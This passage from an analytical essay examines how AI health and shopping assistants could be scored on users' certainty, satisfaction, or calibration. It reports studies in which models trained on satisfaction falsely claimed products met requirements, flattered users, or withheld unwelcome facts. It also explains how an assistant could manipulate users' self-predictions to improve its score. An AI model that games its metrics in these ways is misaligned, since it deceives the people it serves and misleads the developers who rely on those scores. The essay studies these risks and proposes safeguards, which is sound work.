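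A conflict is most likely when the choice is close, when the user leans toward an unsuitable option, or when an important fact is unwelcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) produced such a conflict in a simulated online shop. They trained one version of Llama 3, a small model from 2024, on how satisfied a simulated customer was at the end of the conversation, and another on how satisfied the customer was after learning more about how the purchase had turned out. Then 200 people used one version or the other to try to buy products that met a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

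| | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing had a value of 0 and buying an unsuitable product had a value of −1, so people who used the first version did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their immediate ratings did not reflect this. In simulated conversations, an older model trained in the same way falsely told customers that products met their requirements. Current models are typically larger and may be harder to train into stating plain falsehoods, but they could still omit a side effect without saying anything false.

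Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to training on certainty. They built a model to predict how much each reply would change a person's stated agreement with a political statement, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at every turn. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With the leading models of the time, persuasion increased by about 0.6 points, perhaps because the replies to choose from varied less.

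The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. A model told to make up information produced more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate without clearly changing how persuasive they were. If the same is true of medical advice, developers could penalize false statements without losing much of the gain in the score, but this would not stop a model from presenting true statements selectively.

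### People like being told they are right

Most of the evidence so far concerns what happens to a model during training. Experiments on sycophancy show why training on people's ratings can teach a model the wrong behavior.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The table compares people who got endorsing replies with people who got critical ones.

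| | First imagined disputes | Second imagined disputes | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

People rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers the first and third experiments, the difference in quality was 9% in both. Endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A warm, informal style made no clear difference to how right people felt, which suggests that the agreement mattered more than the tone.

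The experiments had no neutral version of the AI. In the third, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat people's behavior as either justified or unjustified, whatever they had done, so people it criticized unfairly had good reason to give it a low rating. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people reward bad advice, because the critical replies in those disputes matched the human verdict.

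In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions, with an ordinary assistant version for comparison, and tested how often it ended up with the correct answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

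| Instructions | Correct under pressure | Discussions after which people were less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Be objective | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| None | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| Be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% |
| Be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% |

People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. A developer who selected on satisfaction would reject the objective version. But the ratings of the other three did not clearly differ, so the developer would also have no reason to prefer the ordinary version to one that gave up nearly all its correct answers. Perhaps extra flattery didn't raise the ratings because the ordinary version already agreed with people so often.

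This study can't show that people dislike accuracy as such. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the way the objective version disagreed may have put people off. The average change in confidence did not clearly differ between versions, and the overall difference in how often confidence fell was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good with every version.

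### What developers could do instead

The simplest remedy is to use the DCS only as an audit, giving it to some users of a finished assistant but never training on the results. This removes most of the pressure to improve the score, provided that nobody has to reach a particular score before release. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any new model that is predicted to attract fewer hearts, alongside other checks. A similar rule for the DCS would still select for better scores, though less strongly than training would, and a rule that required an average below 25 would block Assistant A. It would be safer to treat an unusual score as a reason to read the conversations, especially if people had become much surer without learning anything.

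Developers could also pair the score with a knowledge test. This would expose an assistant that left out impotence, as long as the test covered the main harms of every option and the questions changed often enough that training could not target them. Adding the two results together would be a mistake, because B would still win if its users scored 5 points lower than A's on knowledge but 9.4 points better on the DCS. Requiring each version's users to reach a minimum knowledge score would avoid this. But an assistant could tell Paul about impotence and then persuade him that it hardly matters, so someone would also have to record his values before the conversation.

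Dropping the three uncertainty items would tie A and B at 25, since Martin answered "agree" to all the others with both. In the earlier example, if this cut Var E from 12 to 4 and changed nothing else, half of each point gained would be real instead of a quarter. However, a firm recommendation would probably affect other items too. If Martin also strongly agreed with the four effective decision items after using B, he would score 17 on the remaining 13 items, and B would again have the better score. Developers would have to drop those four items as well, and even then B could improve its score on the informed subscale by leaving out information.

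Delayed measurement worked well for Liang and colleagues, but mainly because people learned whether the product met their requirement. Waiting alone is not enough, since in one of Hackenburg's experiments 36% to 42% of the change in people's opinions remained a month later. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave below-average ratings to conversations that showed they had acted on the AI's advice, often with regret. But they gave above-average ratings when they had come to believe something false, presumably because most had not noticed. A delayed rating can therefore reflect only the mistakes that people discover, and a man who has surgery never learns how he would have fared with monitoring.

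Liang's method used simulated outcomes in training, which suggests a way around part of this problem. Before filling in the questionnaire, Paul could read realistic accounts of life after surgery and under monitoring, including unwelcome outcomes. Someone other than the assistant's developer would have to write them, without seeing what the assistant had told Paul. If he still felt sure after reading about impotence, his score would mean more than the one he gave five minutes after the recommendation.

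## Would scoring the accuracy of confidence work better?

Scoring the accuracy of confidence would work better than a certainty scale for the facts behind a choice, because people score well only if they are sure of things that are true. Researchers can't score the choice itself this way when no option is correct. They can score people's predictions about how they will feel, but those predictions can come true for the wrong reasons.

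Researchers can check whether a person's confidence matches his accuracy. If he says he is 90% sure of each of many answers and 90% of them are right, he is well calibrated. If only 70% are right, he is overconfident.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring probability forecasts in 1950. For each answer, the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the Brier score is the average squared gap:

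Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose a user gets 70% of questions right both before and after using an assistant, but her stated confidence rises from 70% to 90%:

Before = 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

After = 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

A certainty scale would record a large improvement, although she has learned nothing. The Brier score gets worse.

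The gap is squared so that honesty pays. If someone believes an answer has a probability p of being right and states a probability f, the expected score is:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part does not depend on what the person says, and the second is zero only if f equals p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a scoring rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. If the gap were not squared, people could improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believed 70% would expect an average gap of 0.42 if they reported 70%, and 0.30 if they claimed to be certain.

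Patients have little reason to game a questionnaire, but a developer who trains an assistant on the results does have a reason to. If the questions are fixed in advance, the assistant can improve users' Brier scores only by making their answers more accurate or by matching their confidence more closely to their accuracy. Reassurance would improve the scores of users who know more than they think and worsen everyone else's.

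### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration alone is not enough. A user who is right 70% of the time and says "70%" about every answer is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers differs between the levels of confidence a person uses. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a formula that separates the two:

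Brier score = c(1 − c) + calibration error − resolution

Here c is the overall share of right answers. All three users in this table are right 70% of the time, so c(1 − c) is 0.21 for each.

| What the user says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% on half, 50% on half, and is right that often | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

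The third user could look up only the answers she rated at 50%, but the first would not know which answers to check.

Fleming and Lau also describe a woman who is right 60% of the time, and who says 90% whenever she is right and 80% whenever she is wrong. They write that her resolution is good but could be higher if she varied her ratings more. By their own formula it is already perfect, because her two ratings fully separate right answers from wrong ones. Yet her Brier score is 0.26, and she would get a better score, 0.24, by saying 60% every time. She only needs to learn that she is always wrong when she feels 80% sure, which the Brier score alone would not show.

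Other measures need only confidence ratings, not probabilities. The simplest is average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong ones, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues used another measure, how often a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. Both tend to give higher scores on easy questions. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer to compare how well people's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could have, given what they knew. They call this metacognitive efficiency, and its ideal value is 1.

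These measures are easy to confuse with calibration. Marusich and colleagues used "calibration" to mean whether people were right more often when they were more confident, which is closer to resolution. Their participants rated confidence from 1 to 7, and a rating of 5 is not a probability that anyone could check.

Researchers also have to ask how confident people are in each answer separately. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, describe a Covid quiz for 2,043 hospital visitors. The lowest-scoring quarter got about 35% right and the highest about 55%, but both groups rated their overall knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. When rating individual answers, the lowest scorers were considerably less certain than the highest scorers. The overall rating was probably just a default that nearly everyone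 gave, and using it alone would make the lowest scorers look the most deluded about their knowledge.

### Confidence and knowledge about health

Several studies have collected confidence ratings alongside questions about health. In Lisi's *Navigating the COVID-19 infodemic* (2023), 1,689 people in Great Britain judged whether 28 statements about Covid and general science were true. They were better at judging the Covid statements, but their metacognitive efficiency was lower for Covid (0.82) than for general science (0.98). People with higher efficiency on Covid were more willing to be vaccinated, even after adjustment for knowledge, education and politics. Lisi plausibly attributes the lower efficiency to misinformation, but the survey did not measure what people had read.

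Doctors' confidence is an imperfect guide too. *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* found a correlation of only 0.275 between confidence and accuracy among 405 family doctors. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, trainee anesthetists were right on 91% of the answers they marked as confident and 63% of the others, which is good discrimination. Half of them still gave at least one wrong answer confidently. The trainees got 81% of answers right overall but marked only 64% as confident. The researchers call this underconfidence, which doesn't follow, because a trainee who doesn't mark an answer as confident may still think it is probably right.

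The study most closely related to premature closure is Hong, Son and Kim's *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026). They asked 86 students to diagnose written cases and rate their confidence from 25% to 100%. Some students first studied a list of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, some could consult the list throughout, and some never saw it. In the second of two experiments, students could ask for more symptoms after each diagnosis.

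| | No list | Five minutes with the list | List throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy (average) | 19 points | 31 points | 12 points |
| Asked for more after first diagnosis | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Asked for more after second diagnosis | 45% | 33% | 61% |

The students who had studied briefly were more confident and stopped looking sooner, but their accuracy did not clearly differ from that of the other groups. The five-minute list would therefore have looked better on a certainty scale. Because the comparison is between groups, it doesn't prove that confidence made these students stop. In the first experiment, the same group was also 9 points less accurate than each of the others. That accounts for more than half of its extra overconfidence compared with students who never saw the list, and for a third compared with those who could consult it throughout. Researchers should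 therefore report confidence and accuracy separately, as well as the difference between them.

### What can be scored when no option is correct

Nobody can give Martin a Brier score for choosing monitoring. They can score what he believes about it.

Confidence about facts is the easiest to score. Suppose a questionnaire includes the statement "Surgery for prostate cancer can cause impotence." Martin says it is true and is 95% sure, which scores 0.0025. Paul says it is false and is 80% sure, which scores 0.64. Martin may still be torn between surgery and monitoring, but this doesn't affect his score, because the question is about surgery, not his choice. Scoring this way avoids the false clarity bias that Kaltoft and colleagues described.

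But the results depend on the questions. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes a long dispute over whether people are generally overconfident or only look that way because researchers pick tricky questions. Overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers sample questions at random from a natural setting. So comparing two assistants on the same questions is safer than declaring that users of one are overconfident.

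Researchers can also score how accurately people perceive risks. A trial of a decision aid about heart disease, *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making*, found that the share of people with an accurate idea of their own risk rose by 33 percentage points after they used the aid. When a good estimate of a risk exists, researchers can use it as p in (f − p)² from the formula above, without waiting to see what happens to the patient. In the trial described earlier, 1.5% of men under 65 who were assigned to monitoring died of prostate cancer. If Paul thinks the figure is 20%, his error is (0.20 − 0.015)², or 0.034, whether or not he dies of the disease.

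Squared error understates mistakes about rare harms. If a patient estimates a 2% risk of a serious complication at 0.1%, the estimate is twenty times too low, but the squared error is only about 0.0004. For such risks, reporting how many times too high or too low the estimate was would be better.

### Predicting oneself

The third possibility is to ask people to predict their own future. Martin could state the probability that he will still be on monitoring in a year, that he will rate his quality of life at 7 out of 10 or better, or that in three months he would make the same choice again. These predictions are more relevant to a preference-sensitive decision than facts are, because they concern how an option will suit him.

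People are not very good at predicting how they will feel. In *Expected Versus Experienced Health-Related Quality of Life*, 74 patients predicted how they would feel after cancer surgery. The changes they expected over six months correlated poorly with the changes they experienced (0.4 or less) in every area of life except physical functioning (0.50), one of eight areas measured. In *Accuracy of Expected Symptoms and Subsequent Quality of Life Measures*, patients with chronic lung disease were too optimistic about their emotions and breathlessness. Their positive emotions were 0.26 points lower than predicted after three months and 0.53 points lower after two years. But individual errors varied far more than that (standard deviations of 1.23 and 1.42), so telling everyone to expect a little less would correct only a small part of the problem. In one study in *Preoperative Treatment Expectations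 and Their Association with Postoperative Quality of Life*, transplant patients' lives improved after the operation, but by less than they had expected.

People can also be too pessimistic. *Decision-making strategies* cites research in which healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39, where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. Healthy people rated life with a colostomy at 0.80, and patients rated it at 0.92. The ratings came from different people, so they don't directly test how well people predict their own experience. But the gap narrowed when researchers asked people to think about how they would adapt. An assistant could ask the same of a man who assumes that incontinence would ruin his life, and his later ratings would show whether it had helped.

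None of these results can be used to calculate a Brier score, because the patients predicted levels rather than probabilities. It is hard to find studies that asked patients how likely they were to follow through on a choice, or to endorse it later, and then checked whether they did, so the proposal is largely untested where it would be most useful.

Some of these predictions would also be easier than others. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* reports that 12% of patients had moderate to strong regret two weeks after a primary care appointment. *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* reports that 39% had high regret after treatment. Someone who knew only these rates, and gave them as each patient's chance of regret, would score 0.11 for the first group and 0.24 for the second, so a lower score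 in primary care would not mean that its patients knew themselves better.

### Too few decisions, and too much luck

A person makes few major medical decisions, and one prediction isn't enough to tell whether Martin is well calibrated. Even long tests can be unreliable for individuals. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and found that most gave inconsistent results when the same people repeated the test. When Rahnev distorted 2% of the confidence ratings, scores based on 400 answers fell by about one standard deviation, compared with only a third of one for scores based on 50 answers.

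This objection is serious for scoring patients but less so for scoring assistants, because researchers can pool the answers of everyone who used each assistant. *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions* reports that researchers who had submitted papers put the chance of acceptance at a median of 70%, nearly three times the actual rate. No single author's guess could have shown this overestimate. But pooling can also hide errors. If half the people who say "80%" are always right and the other half are right 60% of the time, the group looks perfectly calibrated even though nobody in it is.

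Pooling also averages out luck, but it takes many people. Suppose the users of two assistants are right 70% of the time, but one group reports 70% confidence and the other 90%. With one prediction per person, a trial would need about 820 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Brier scores. With ten unrelated questions per person, about 82 users in each group would be enough. This favors factual questions, because a study can ask each person ten in one sitting but may get only one outcome per patient when the prediction is about regret.

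### Predictions that make themselves true

A worse problem is that people tend to justify their choices after making them. Suppose Paul says he is 95% sure that in three months he will still endorse his choice of surgery, and Martin says 60% about monitoring. Both then talk themselves into being satisfied. Paul scores 0.0025 and Martin 0.16, so the careless decision gets the better score. Martin's forecast was too low, since being torn between two options is no reason to expect to be unhappy with either. But Paul's score shows only that he predicted his own satisfaction, not that surgery suited him better than monitoring would have.

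Making a prediction can also change what a person does. *Increasing organ donation via anticipated regret (INORDAR)* cites a study in which students rated how they would feel after unsafe sex, and reported using condoms more five months later. That was good for the students, but it violates the assumption that a forecast does not affect the outcome. Scoring rules depend on this assumption to reward honesty, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on them makes it.

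Suppose Paul's chance of going through with surgery is 30% plus half of whatever probability he states, because he likes to keep his word. If he says 60%, the chance is 60%, so he is right and his expected Brier score is 0.24. If he says 100%, the chance is only 80%, but his expected score is 0.20. Exaggerating improves his expected score, although the Brier score is strictly proper when predictions don't affect outcomes.

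Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this weakness for some kinds of influence. For yes-or-no predictions with limited influence, they can design rules that make the best report as close to honest as they like, but they show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

An assistant has more influence than Paul's own statement. If users are 60% likely to stick with a choice and say so, their average score is 0.24. If the assistant raises that likelihood to 95% by reminding them of their promise, praising the choice and avoiding unwelcome facts, and they predict this, their average score is 0.05. They look better calibrated and more self-aware, but some of them would have been right to change their minds. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation. It also constructs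 rules that remove the incentive in a simple model, but it is unclear whether they would work for an assistant that talks to someone every day for three months.

It would be safer not to train assistants on self-predictions. Researchers could still use them to audit an assistant, if someone else collected the predictions and the follow-up answers and the assistant saw neither. They could also ask a random half of users for predictions, to measure how much being asked changes what people do. Training on factual questions carries much less of this risk, because an assistant can't change how many men became impotent in a trial that has already ended.

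### What calibration can replace

A knowledge test with a confidence rating after each answer could replace the informed subscale as evidence that an assistant has informed people, and the uncertainty subscale as evidence that users have good reason to be more certain. It can't replace either as a measure of how people feel, and a clinician who wants to know whether a patient is distressed or under pressure still has to ask.

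Researchers should report the knowledge score as well. Someone who says "50%" about every true-or-false statement, and guesses, is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing.

For everything else, calibration supplements other measures. An informed choice also has to fit the person's values, which confidence ratings don't measure. Paul could learn every fact about surgery, have the right confidence in each, and still choose an operation that conflicts with what he cares about.

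Someone also has to decide which knowledge is relevant. In a surgical trial that Sprosen and colleagues cite, 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details. A test for men like Paul should focus on facts that could change their choice. Ten such questions with confidence ratings would take a few minutes, but they would reveal his mistake only if one of them was about impotence.
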